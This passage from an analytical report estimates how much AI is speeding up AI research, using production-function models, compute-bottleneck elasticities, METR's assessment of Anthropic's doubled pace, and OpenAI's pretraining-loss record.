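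The square-root rule that METR uses for documents and code allows for this kind of shift. For other splits of the working week, the matching rule is that a speed-up of s on a share f of the work raises the value of the output by s to the power f. If AI makes half of the work nine times as fast, the labour uplift is √9 = 3, while Amdahl's law gives 1.8. The two rules need very different shares for a threefold gain:

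| How much faster AI makes its part | Share needed under Amdahl's law | Share needed if work can shift |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 100% | 100% |
| 5 times | 83% | 68% |
| 10 times | 74% | 48% |
| 50 times | 68% | 28% |
| Without limit | 67% | close to 0% |

The bottom row shows that the second rule cannot hold everywhere, because no company could triple its research by making perfect graphs instantly. The rule is too generous when AI becomes extremely fast at a small part of the job. Amdahl's law is too strict because it assumes that people keep doing the old tasks in the old proportions. The true speed-up is probably closer to Amdahl's law over a few weeks, while projects and teams stay the same, and further from it over a year.

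Another reply to Amdahl's law is that a company can put more labour into the slow parts. Engineers who no longer write code can help clear the backlog of code waiting for review, and AI can do some of the reviewing. Anthropic now has Claude check proposed changes to its codebase. The company tested this reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the company's chatbot website.

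Relieving one bottleneck can make a big difference. Suppose coding takes half of researchers' time, reviewing a quarter and deciding what to do a quarter. If AI makes only the coding ten times as fast, S is 1.8. If it also makes reviewing ten times as fast, the work takes 0.25 + 0.075 = 0.325 of the original time, and S rises to 3.1. Deciding what to do then takes up more than three-quarters of the remaining time, so any further gain depends mostly on the kind of judgment models have been worst at. Anthropic accepts that this judgment might not improve with more data and computing, though it considers a stall unlikely.

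Faster review can miss more errors, and the formula doesn't account for this. Chan and colleagues point out that automated researchers would produce more code, experiments and decisions to check per hour, and that people might find AI's errors harder to notice than their own. A company that tripled its speed by checking less carefully would get the same S as one that did so by improving its checks.

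### What nobody outside can see

To use either rule, one needs to know how researchers divided their time before AI and how they divide it now, which benchmarks do not measure. Chan and colleagues note that most benchmarks test software engineering and neglect coming up with ideas and deciding which to pursue. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also calls existing benchmarks insufficient and says that outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

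Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures, including how researchers spend their time, how many of them a company employs, how it divides its computing between uses, and what share of its research budget goes to capital, such as computing, rather than people. This last figure could help settle the dispute over Amdahl's law. If human judgment is the main bottleneck, companies should compete harder for the people who have it, and pay should keep its share of the budget. If AI can replace much of that labour, companies should shift spending towards computing. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day, or almost $6 million over 250 working days. That is an extreme case, and average use would be more informative.

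Even less is known about the effects of automation. Chan and colleagues found little data on whether AI speeds up safety research as much as other AI research, or on how often its mistakes get past human reviewers. They suggest that companies start with tests and staff surveys that cover safety research separately. Some of the other figures would be commercially sensitive, so the paper recommends that companies report them to governments in confidence, perhaps with only industry-wide totals made public.

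## Converting faster researchers into faster progress

A labour uplift of three does not make AI systems improve three times as fast. Estimating the overall pace from labour uplift requires accounting for the computing power that experiments need, and then for growth in the computing power used for training.

### From labour to software progress

Economists use production functions, formulas that take the amount of each input and give the amount of output. For AI research the usual choice is the Cobb-Douglas function:

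research input = labour^a × (experiment computing)^(1 − a)

The weight a, between zero and one, sets how much labour matters. When a is one half, labour and computing matter equally, and research input is the square root of their product. Tripling both then triples research input, because √(3 × 3) = 3. Tripling labour alone multiplies it by only √3, or about 1.7. METR's rule for documents and code applies the same formula to one person's week.

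If software progress speeds up in proportion to research input, the software multiplier M follows directly from the labour uplift U:

M = √U

Tripling the speed of software progress therefore takes an uplift of nine.

Equal weights are a convenient guess. Kwa uses weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for computing, as suggested by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. These turn an uplift of three into a multiplier of 1.8. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) considers a weight of two-thirds on computing, which would give a multiplier of only 1.4.

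AI assistants also run on chips, so Cunningham and colleagues list the computing needed to run them as a separate possible bottleneck. If a company uses a fifth of its experiment chips to run assistants, an uplift of three speeds up progress by a factor of √(3 × 0.8), or 1.55, instead of 1.7.

Companies also keep buying chips, and it is easy to credit AI with the resulting gains. Kwa notes that computing is tripling every year, which raises research input about 1.6-fold a year at Greenblatt's weights. If computing grew eightfold in two years while the labour uplift reached 3.5, research input would be 5.1 times as large. AI assistance would account for a factor of two, and the software multiplier counts only that factor because computing would have grown anyway.

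### From software progress to the overall pace

The doublings of effective compute are the doublings of training computation and of software efficiency added together. Let s be the share of those doublings that came from software before AI began to help. If training computing keeps growing as before, the overall pace P is:

P = (1 − s) + s × M

Suppose a laboratory triples both its training compute and its software efficiency each year, so that effective compute grows ninefold and s is one half. With a labour uplift of three, software progress is 1.73 times as fast, so software efficiency grows 6.7-fold in a year instead of threefold. Effective compute then grows about 20-fold in a year, which would have taken 1.37 years without the uplift.

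For a desired pace P, the same formulas give M = 1 + (P − 1)/s and U = M². The table shows the calculation in both directions. Where it gives a range, the two ends assume that software supplies half and two-thirds of the growth.

| What happens | Labour uplift | Software multiplier | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour uplift triples | 3 | 1.7 | 1.4 to 1.5 |
| Software multiplier triples | 9 | 3 | 2 to 2.3 |
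| Overall pace doubles | 6.3 to 9 | 2.5 to 3 | 2 |
| Overall pace triples | 16 to 25 | 4 to 5 | 3 |

With a labour uplift of three, the laboratory makes a year's worth of its old progress in eight or nine months. Tripling the overall pace takes an uplift of at least 16. The imagined laboratory at the start of this report needed only about 12, because Greenblatt gives labour slightly more weight.

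Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* also assumes that software supplies half of progress, but equates three years of progress in one year with six years of software progress, not five. Its simulations hold computing fixed, so software has to supply all three years of progress. When computing keeps growing, it supplies half a year of progress, and software needs to supply only the other two and a half, which takes five years of software progress.

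The share s is uncertain because nobody knows how fast software was improving. If training computing triples each year, a share of one half means software efficiency also triples, and a share of two-thirds means it grows ninefold. Anson Ho's best guess, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), is that it grows about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between two and 50. Across that range, a labour uplift of three gives an overall pace of 1.3 to 1.6, so the result changes fairly little.

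### Cotra's calculation

In November 2026, Cotra used this reasoning to work out what METR's finding of a doubled pace at Anthropic implied about the company's researchers. Cotra reasoned that software would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before to double the overall pace, then widened the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it were both uncertain. Squaring those figures gives a labour uplift of roughly four to nine times.

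That is the uplift needed at the moment the pace doubles. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries faster, so the uplift has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra guessed that after several months of this, Anthropic's researchers might need an uplift of about ten, though it could be substantially more or less.

Anthropic staff informally reported an uplift of about 12. Cotra found the match surprisingly good, but it is weak support because people have judged their own speed-ups so badly. If the staff overestimated by a factor of 1.5, as the programmers in METR's 2025 trial did, the true figure would be about eight, which is still in Cotra's initial range and far above three.

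Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, put the part of the faster pace that METR attributed to AI at 1.7. They stressed that this is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive. According to the formulas, an overall pace of 1.7 requires a labour uplift of 4.2 to 5.8, while a labour uplift of 1.7 raises the overall pace to only about 1.2. An AI that only tripled researchers' speed would therefore be less powerful than what Anthropic already seems to have.

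### How scarce computing can cap the gain

In the Cobb-Douglas function, enough labour can always make up for a lack of computing power, so a millionfold uplift would make software progress a thousand times as fast on the same chips. Many economists and AI researchers doubt this, because at some point even the best researchers have to wait for experiments to finish.

The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. The Cobb-Douglas function has an elasticity of exactly one. Above one, labour can replace computing more easily. Below one, the two need each other, and adding labour alone eventually stops helping. A more general formula lets σ vary, here with equal weights:

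research input = [½ × computing^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

If σ = 0.7, ρ is about −0.43. Suppose computing and labour both equal one before AI, and labour then grows while computing stays fixed. Because ρ is negative, labour^ρ shrinks towards zero, and the sum in the brackets falls from one towards one half. However much labour grows, research input cannot exceed (½)^(1/ρ), which is 2^2.33, or about five.

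| Labour uplift | Software multiplier, σ = 1 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 0.7 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 25 | 5 | 3.9 | 3 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 10 | 6 | 3.7 | 2 |
| Unlimited | no limit | 32 | 5 | 2 |

At an uplift of three, the elasticity makes little difference across this range, but the uplift needed to triple the overall pace depends heavily on it. If σ is 0.7, that uplift rises from 16 to about 200 when software supplies two-thirds of the growth, and from 25 to more than 500,000 when it supplies half. If σ is 0.5, no uplift can triple the pace without more computing power.

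### What the evidence says about the elasticity

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from what AI companies buy. When computing gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily replace people with computing will shift its budget strongly towards chips. They compared research computing per employee with the ratio of wages to computing prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

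The baseline estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing, was 2.58, which means that the two replace each other easily. A second estimate, which measured computing by the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, gave a σ of −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the theory, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labour is useless without extra experiments. With equal weights on labour and computing, an uplift of three makes software progress 1.9 times as fast under the baseline estimate, and an uplift of 25 makes it ten times as fast. If σ is zero, neither uplift speeds it up.

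The two estimates conflict because the price of computing fell while the largest models grew. Companies bought so much of the cheaper computing that its share of their spending rose, which suggests that computing could replace people. But experiments close to the size of the largest models became more expensive relative to wages, and companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on them, which suggests that people could not replace experiments.

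Whitfill and Wu do not say which version is right. The baseline has better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the result. The data are poor in any case. Headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages were pieced together from job postings and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was one-third of training computing for every company and year. This assumption determines the number of near-frontier experiments, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, which would make research computing much larger than training computing, rather than a third of it.

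Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett (2025) argue for a strong bottleneck in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They borrow an elasticity of 0.7 from a study of labour and capital in American manufacturing because nobody had a good figure for AI research. They also note that, of the software fields they compared, AI had the fastest growth in experiment computing and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. This is consistent with progress depending on experiments, but it does not show how far extra labour could replace them, and Erdil and Barnett admit that all their evidence is weak.

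They also argued that programmers had been automating their own work for decades without dramatically accelerating science. That argument looks weaker after METR's findings at Anthropic. With equal weights and σ = 0.5, AI assistance could never multiply the overall pace by more than about 1.7, or by more than 1.5 if software supplied only half of progress. Anthropic would already be at or beyond the limit. METR's margin of error is too wide for this to settle the matter, and an elasticity of 0.7 is still compatible with a doubled pace. Doubling the pace at that elasticity would take a labour uplift of 12 to 26, and Anthropic's staff report an uplift of 12.

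Ho describes another bottleneck, in the computing for training rather than for experiments. Some methods save more computation in larger training runs. In one set of tests, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in small runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. Part of measured software progress comes from using such methods in ever larger runs, and faster researchers would not speed up that part.

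This lowers s in the conversion. Suppose software seems to supply two-thirds of progress, but half of its contribution really comes from larger training runs. Then only one-third of progress responds to research, and an uplift of three makes overall progress 1.2 times as fast instead of 1.5 times. Tripling the pace would take an uplift of 49 instead of 16. Ho thinks this bottleneck is probably strong but doubts that it explains everything, because models improved a lot in the year before the essay without much growth in training computing. Better training data could explain that improvement, and AI might speed up work on data without larger runs.

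### Making experiments go further

Tom Davidson argues against a hard cap in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He says that researchers need experiments, and that computing matters only because experiments use it. If better methods halve the computation needed to train a model of a given ability, a company can run twice as many experiments at that level on the same chips, so software progress would ease the computing bottleneck.

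A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models count, and that better methods do not let researchers run more of these if the largest models grow to use all the computing available. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments the world could run fell sharply over the previous decade, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet software progress did not slow down. Researchers must therefore have learned enough from smaller experiments.

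There is some historical evidence for the sceptic's view, however. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a University of Chicago review, which found that the largest advances in methods had needed a lot of computing to develop and test. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Small experiments may be enough to produce steady, modest improvements, while the rare large ones still depend on more chips becoming available.

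Faster researchers could also choose their experiments better. They could think longer about each design, drop ideas likely to fail and stop a run as soon as it looks hopeless. They could also make the code more efficient so each run takes less time. A washing-machine factory has far fewer ways to save on machinery by thinking harder, so Davidson expects estimates from manufacturing to exaggerate the bottleneck in AI research. Those estimates also tend to come from periods when the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, and they usually measure the effect after about a year. Over longer periods, firms find new ways of working that suit the inputs they have, and the measured elasticity is closer to one.

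Davidson guesses that σ lies between 0.83 and one, which puts the cap on the software multiplier at about 30 or higher. He bases this on his judgment of what AI researchers could do with nearly unlimited help, informed by conversations with some of them. He finds a cap below ten implausible, but says a sceptic could reasonably accept a cap that low. For a labour uplift of three, Davidson's guess gives a multiplier of about 1.7, and the manufacturing figures give about 1.6.

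Researchers expect experiments to remain a bottleneck, though few have been asked. Forethought, which reached the same conclusion, drew on interviews in March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewees imagined that their company had 30 AI copies of every person, each thinking 30 times as fast, while computing power grew only at its usual rate.

In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times. If they are right, better judgment gets much more out of the same chips, and formulas based only on the quantity of labour leave this out. This effect is smaller in the threefold case, because that AI is weakest at choosing what to work on.

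Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop progress from accelerating further. Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking how much computing each gain required. Economic models have not settled the question either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) leaves the bottlenecks in experiment and training computing to future research.

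Ho and Whitfill propose that companies test the bottleneck directly by randomly assigning research teams different computing budgets. The budgets would have to differ greatly for the results to be informative. With equal weights, halving a team's computing would slow its research by 29 percent if σ is one and by 31 percent if σ is 0.7, a difference too small to detect in any realistic trial. Cutting the budget to a tenth would slow research by 68 percent or 76 percent, but a company in a race is unlikely to do that to a team whose work it needs.

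## Reading the speed-up off the record of new models

Another way to estimate the speed-up is to check whether test scores are rising faster from one model to the next than they used to, and then work out how much of the change AI caused. Because this approach starts from finished models, it doesn't require guessing what researchers would have done without AI or how much a shortage of chips limited their extra speed. It counts every kind of help that AI gives, including help with choosing experiments. But it also counts the effects of everything else that changed in the same period, such as larger training runs, new staff and new training methods.

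### Putting old and new models on one scale

No single benchmark can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026, because a test that suits one is far too hard or too easy for the other. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks of overlapping difficulty into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Anthropic calculates its own version, the AECI, which includes models it has not released.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets out the calculation for a mathematics index of the same kind. Each model has an ability θ. Each question has a difficulty b, and a number a for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The chance that a model answers correctly is:

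P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Epoch AI finds the values that best match the models' answers, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

When a is one, a model whose ability equals the difficulty of a question gets it right half the time. One more unit of ability raises that to 73 percent. But if the model is four units above the difficulty, one more unit raises its success rate only from 98.2 to 99.3 percent, and a few faulty questions could hide the gain. Scores therefore become unreliable as models reach the top of the available tests, as they increasingly do on Anthropic's benchmarks. A single score can be imprecise even well below the top. Epoch AI gives the December 2024 version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash an ECI of 135, with an interval from 124 to 137.

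A more basic difficulty is that a point on the index may not represent the same amount of improvement at every level, so the step from 150 to 160 may not be as large an improvement as the step from 130 to 140. Suppose a company's models gain 15 points in one year and 30 in the next. The pace seems to have doubled, but if each later point represents half as much improvement as an earlier one, the pace has not changed. Doubling every score would not affect the comparison, since both years' gains would double, but rescaling only the upper part of the index could create or remove an apparent acceleration.

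Capabilities had also sped up once before, when AI could do little to help with research. In April 2026 Epoch AI compared how well several trends fitted four measures going back to 2023 or earlier. On three of them (the ECI, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index), progress had clearly accelerated. Two straight lines fitted best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the ordinary ones. Epoch AI could not separate the effects of reasoning, heavier use of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) and more computing when answering, because all three arrived within a few months of each other.

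The fourth measure, based on unusual machine learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and companies have not focused their training on that setting. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. But the three measures that did show acceleration consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Progress on work that is harder to check may have sped up less.

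### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the most thorough attempt so far to estimate the speed-up this way. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had a team equivalent to two or three full-time staff at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no money from Anthropic, but it used free access to the company's models, mostly to analyse the data.

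METR could include models that the public had never seen. It dated each one by when most Anthropic employees could start using it (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). That is also when a model can start helping to build its successor. METR did not ask to try these models itself, so it relied on scores that Anthropic supplied.

In METR's main analysis, AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, puts the new trend at about 29 points a year, so the old one must have been about 15.

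How far the estimate moves depends on what METR varies:

| Analysis | AECI growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 |
| 95 percent interval, for errors in the models' scores | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The interval in the second row doesn't account for uncertainty about which models to include or how the scale should work. The third row largely reflects the scale's lack of a natural unit. METR tried different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and most fitted the data about equally well. A value of 1.1 would leave hardly any acceleration to explain.

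METR offers two explanations for the low figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later improvement look too steep and mean that 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, so that comparing its models with theirs understates its progress, in which case 1.4 is too low.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the team would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The judgment also rests on evidence other than the AECI, and it covers only well-specified tasks. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, without mentioning the limit to well-specified tasks. That limit matters because a company could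 double its progress on tasks with clear answers while its models' judgment about what to research improved at the old rate.

### A faster trend or a single jump

A jump can look like a faster trend when there are only a few models to go by. Mowshowitz points out that, from Anthropic's public models alone, one could argue that capabilities jumped once with Mythos and otherwise rose at the old rate. The difference matters for forecasts because a company gains a fixed amount from a single jump but keeps gaining on a steeper trend. The unreleased models are evidence against a jump alone, since they continue the steep rise after Mythos. Adding them raised the estimate to 1.9, from the 1.7 that Anthropic had given in an earlier model's documentation.

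A combination of a jump and a steeper slope is harder to exclude. When dprkay redrew METR's chart, a jump with Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fit the data quite well. In that case, Anthropic's models now gain about 25 points a year, not 29. Two of the unreleased models also have the same dates as public ones and score within two points of them. dprkay thinks these are versions of the same underlying models. If so, the chart contains less independent evidence than its number of dots suggests.

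Mythos belongs to a larger family of models than Anthropic's earlier flagship, Opus, but Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw the company's figures for training compute and was confident that faster growth in compute did not explain the acceleration. That leaves better methods, data and experiments, which either AI or people could have improved.

### How much of the change AI caused

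Anthropic's staff disagreed about what caused the speed-up. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. The report that AI made staff about 12 times as fast came from informal polls on the company's messaging system, in which people voted with emoji. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence.

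METR judged that causes other than AI probably played a large part when progress first sped up in late 2025. It guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for most of the remaining acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent, but called this judgment substantially uncertain. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers had seen early signs that it might soon. Most of the effect would therefore have to come from AI helping people.

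*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a collection of LessWrong comments begun in 2024 and still being added to after METR's assessment appeared, offers a rival explanation. Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning that OpenAI got a year earlier. The best ECI scores across the industry started rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, and the new trend has been roughly straight since. When nostalgebraist separated the companies, the change came from OpenAI, the first to use reinforcement learning heavily to train reasoning models. Anthropic showed no such change until late 2025, when its slope also doubled. Each company sped up once, by about the same factor. The industry as a whole did not speed up twice, which would have brought it to four times its old pace.

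An industry's overall growth can also speed up when no single company's does. Todd gives the example of revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* OpenAI's revenue has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so their combined revenue grows faster as Anthropic's share of it increases. Similarly, the industry's best score can start to climb faster because a company that was already improving faster has taken the lead.

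nostalgebraist's account explains the timing well, and it fits METR's view that AI was not the main cause in late 2025. The two disagree about the months since. The steady slope does not favour either of them, because OpenAI's slope also stayed steep after its own change in 2024. A further steepening would be more informative. A switch to a better training method should produce a new straight line, while help from AI should grow as the AI gets better, and bend the line upwards. The public data are too sparse to show such a bend. METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit were among the things Anthropic redacted.

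### From a doubled pace to a speed-up of 1.7

Lifland and colleagues, at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, combined METR's two judgments, a pace of about two and an AI share of about 80 percent, into an AI-caused speed-up of 1.7. The simplest sum gives slightly more. A pace of two is 100 percent faster than before, 80 percent of that is 0.8, and 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. But causes of growth usually multiply, so it makes more sense to divide the acceleration into factors:

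2 = 2^0.8 × 2^0.2 ≈ 1.74 × 1.15

AI accounts for the first factor, and everything else accounts for the second. Starting from the measured AECI slope of 1.9 gives 1.67, which also rounds to 1.7.

The result is only as good as the two judgments. The table applies the same calculation to the figures that METR said would not surprise it, and to a smaller share for AI:

| Overall pace | AI-caused pace if AI's share is half | AI-caused pace if AI's share is 80 percent |
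|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 2.4 |

Under the conversion in the previous section, a labour uplift of three would multiply the overall pace by about 1.4 or 1.5. The central estimate of 1.7 is above that, which would mean Anthropic's AI has more than tripled the speed of its researchers. The low end of the table would mean it has not yet done so. Even the high end is less than a tripling of the overall pace.

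The calculation also mixes two periods. The doubled pace is an average since October 2025, while the 80 percent applies only to October 2026. In one of their forecasts, Lifland and colleagues assume that AI's contribution rose from 1.2 in May 2026 to 1.7 in November. If the other causes had stayed as strong, the overall pace should have kept rising. For it to have stayed near two, they must have weakened as AI's contribution grew. This is possible, because the benefit of a new training method or a wave of hiring can wear off. The scores are also too noisy to rule out a gradual rise in the overall pace. Either way, the 1.7 depends on a change within the year that the published scores do not show.

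Many specialists had expected a smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026. Lifland and colleagues have since made their forecast dates much earlier.

### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR published a table of the evidence it had seen but could not describe, including important intermediate measurements, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. These are close to the figures an outsider would need to settle the dispute over causes. An estimate of progress in algorithms would measure software progress directly, without relying on the index, which lacks a unit. Separate figures for pretraining and reinforcement learning could show whether nostalgebraist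 is right.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa quotes his defence that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. The defence is reasonable, because a method that doubles one company's pace would be valuable to every rival. For the same reason, companies will usually most want to keep secret the evidence that is most useful for judging how fast they are moving.

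METR also disclosed some weaknesses in the process. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. One member of METR's team had discussed a job at Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR added that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. None of this shows that the estimate is wrong, but METR said that readers, who cannot see the evidence, have to rely more than would be ideal on the judgment of the people who have seen it.

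### Anthropic's own estimate and its threshold

Three months earlier, in its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic had given a lower estimate, writing that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in its models.

Anthropic also gave METR a private version of the report, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR used the private figures to estimate an acceleration of 1.97 by one leading indicator. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

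The exact number mattered because Anthropic had set a twofold speed-up as a threshold. As Cotra summarises the policy that took effect in July 2026, the company counts progress as "dramatically accelerated" if it meets two conditions. Overall capabilities must be improving, or expected to improve, at twice the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much to research. The speed-up must also plausibly be due to AI automating research, not to faster growth in computing or other inputs.

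In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning. Anthropic said in a securities filing that same week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, concluded from METR's findings and the policy that Anthropic had already met it.

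Part of this disagreement comes from measuring different things. Anthropic's public statement described how much AI had sped up the company's work. If Lifland and colleagues are right that AI alone had raised the pace 1.7-fold, the statement was still true in November. The threshold applies to the total pace, and AI only has to be a plausible cause of the acceleration, so a company can meet it even if AI alone has less than doubled the pace.

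The baselines differ as well. METR compared the past year with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, which it thought might have been an unusually slow stretch for Anthropic. The policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate. If that rate was a fifth faster than METR's average, METR's doubling would be an acceleration of only 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7, by the policy's standard. Anthropic's models could then have been improving as fast as METR thought without crossing the policy's threshold of two. The AECI estimate's interval, from 1.5 to 2.8, is too wide to show whether a company has passed two, let alone to distinguish 1.97 from two. A rule that depends on such a measurement leaves a lot to the judgment of whoever applies it, in this case the company.

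### Pretraining loss

Later in November OpenAI published a different kind of record, based on pretraining loss rather than benchmark scores. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how well a model predicts text before any further training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning therefore cannot explain a faster fall in loss. This makes pretraining loss a useful check on arguments like nostalgebraist's about Anthropic, though OpenAI's figures cannot establish what happened at another company.

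*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate the loss. The model reads a text it has not seen before, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and gives a probability for each possible next token. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. If those probabilities were 90, 50 and 25 percent, the negative logarithms are 0.11, 0.69 and 1.39, and the loss is 0.73. A model that gave every correct token a 48 percent chance would have the same loss.

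In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argues that most of a modern AI's intelligence comes from learning to predict text, and that everyone should therefore track how fast companies get better at it. Pachocki published the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on code that the company wrote and kept out of their training.

OpenAI gave loss figures for 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fitted two lines to the data, leaving out an internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability that a model assigned to the correct token grew by about 2 percent a year at the old rate and grows by about 17 percent a year at the new one.

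OpenAI's loss could fall seven times as fast as before without its research going seven times as fast. Loss normally falls towards a floor, and each tenfold increase in effective compute removes roughly the same fraction of the remaining distance. If it removes a tenth and the distance is 0.4, three such increases lower the loss by 0.04, then 0.036, then about 0.032. Loss should therefore fall more slowly over time when effective compute grows steadily. For loss to fall seven times as fast, effective compute for pretraining would have to double more than seven times as often. AI assistance is unlikely to have done that when Anthropic's overall pace only doubled, so something else probably contributed.

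gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, another set of LessWrong comments, proposes an explanation that needs no help from AI. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Then, around March 2026, it finished a model known as Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could now apply its accumulated methods and use much larger amounts of computing that it had been unable to put to work in pretraining. In gw's view this is the explanation to beat, and METR should have included it.

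The record supports the view that pretraining stalled and then caught up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. If so, neither the old slope nor the new one represents OpenAI's normal rate. Spreading the total fall in loss evenly over the four or so years since GPT-3.5 gives roughly 0.045 a year. The recent rate is then three to four times the average, rather than seven times. That would still be fast, but a catch-up is always faster than the average over the stall and the recovery together.

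If gw is right, the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up its old ideas and spare computing. Mowshowitz notes that an unreleased model already scores clearly better than GPT-6.2, so the fall had not obviously slowed by November. Pachocki thinks a burst of advances in training methods, with AI contributing, could come as early as 2027. That suggests AI's largest contribution to pretraining at OpenAI was still to come, and that people and computing account for much of the fall so far.

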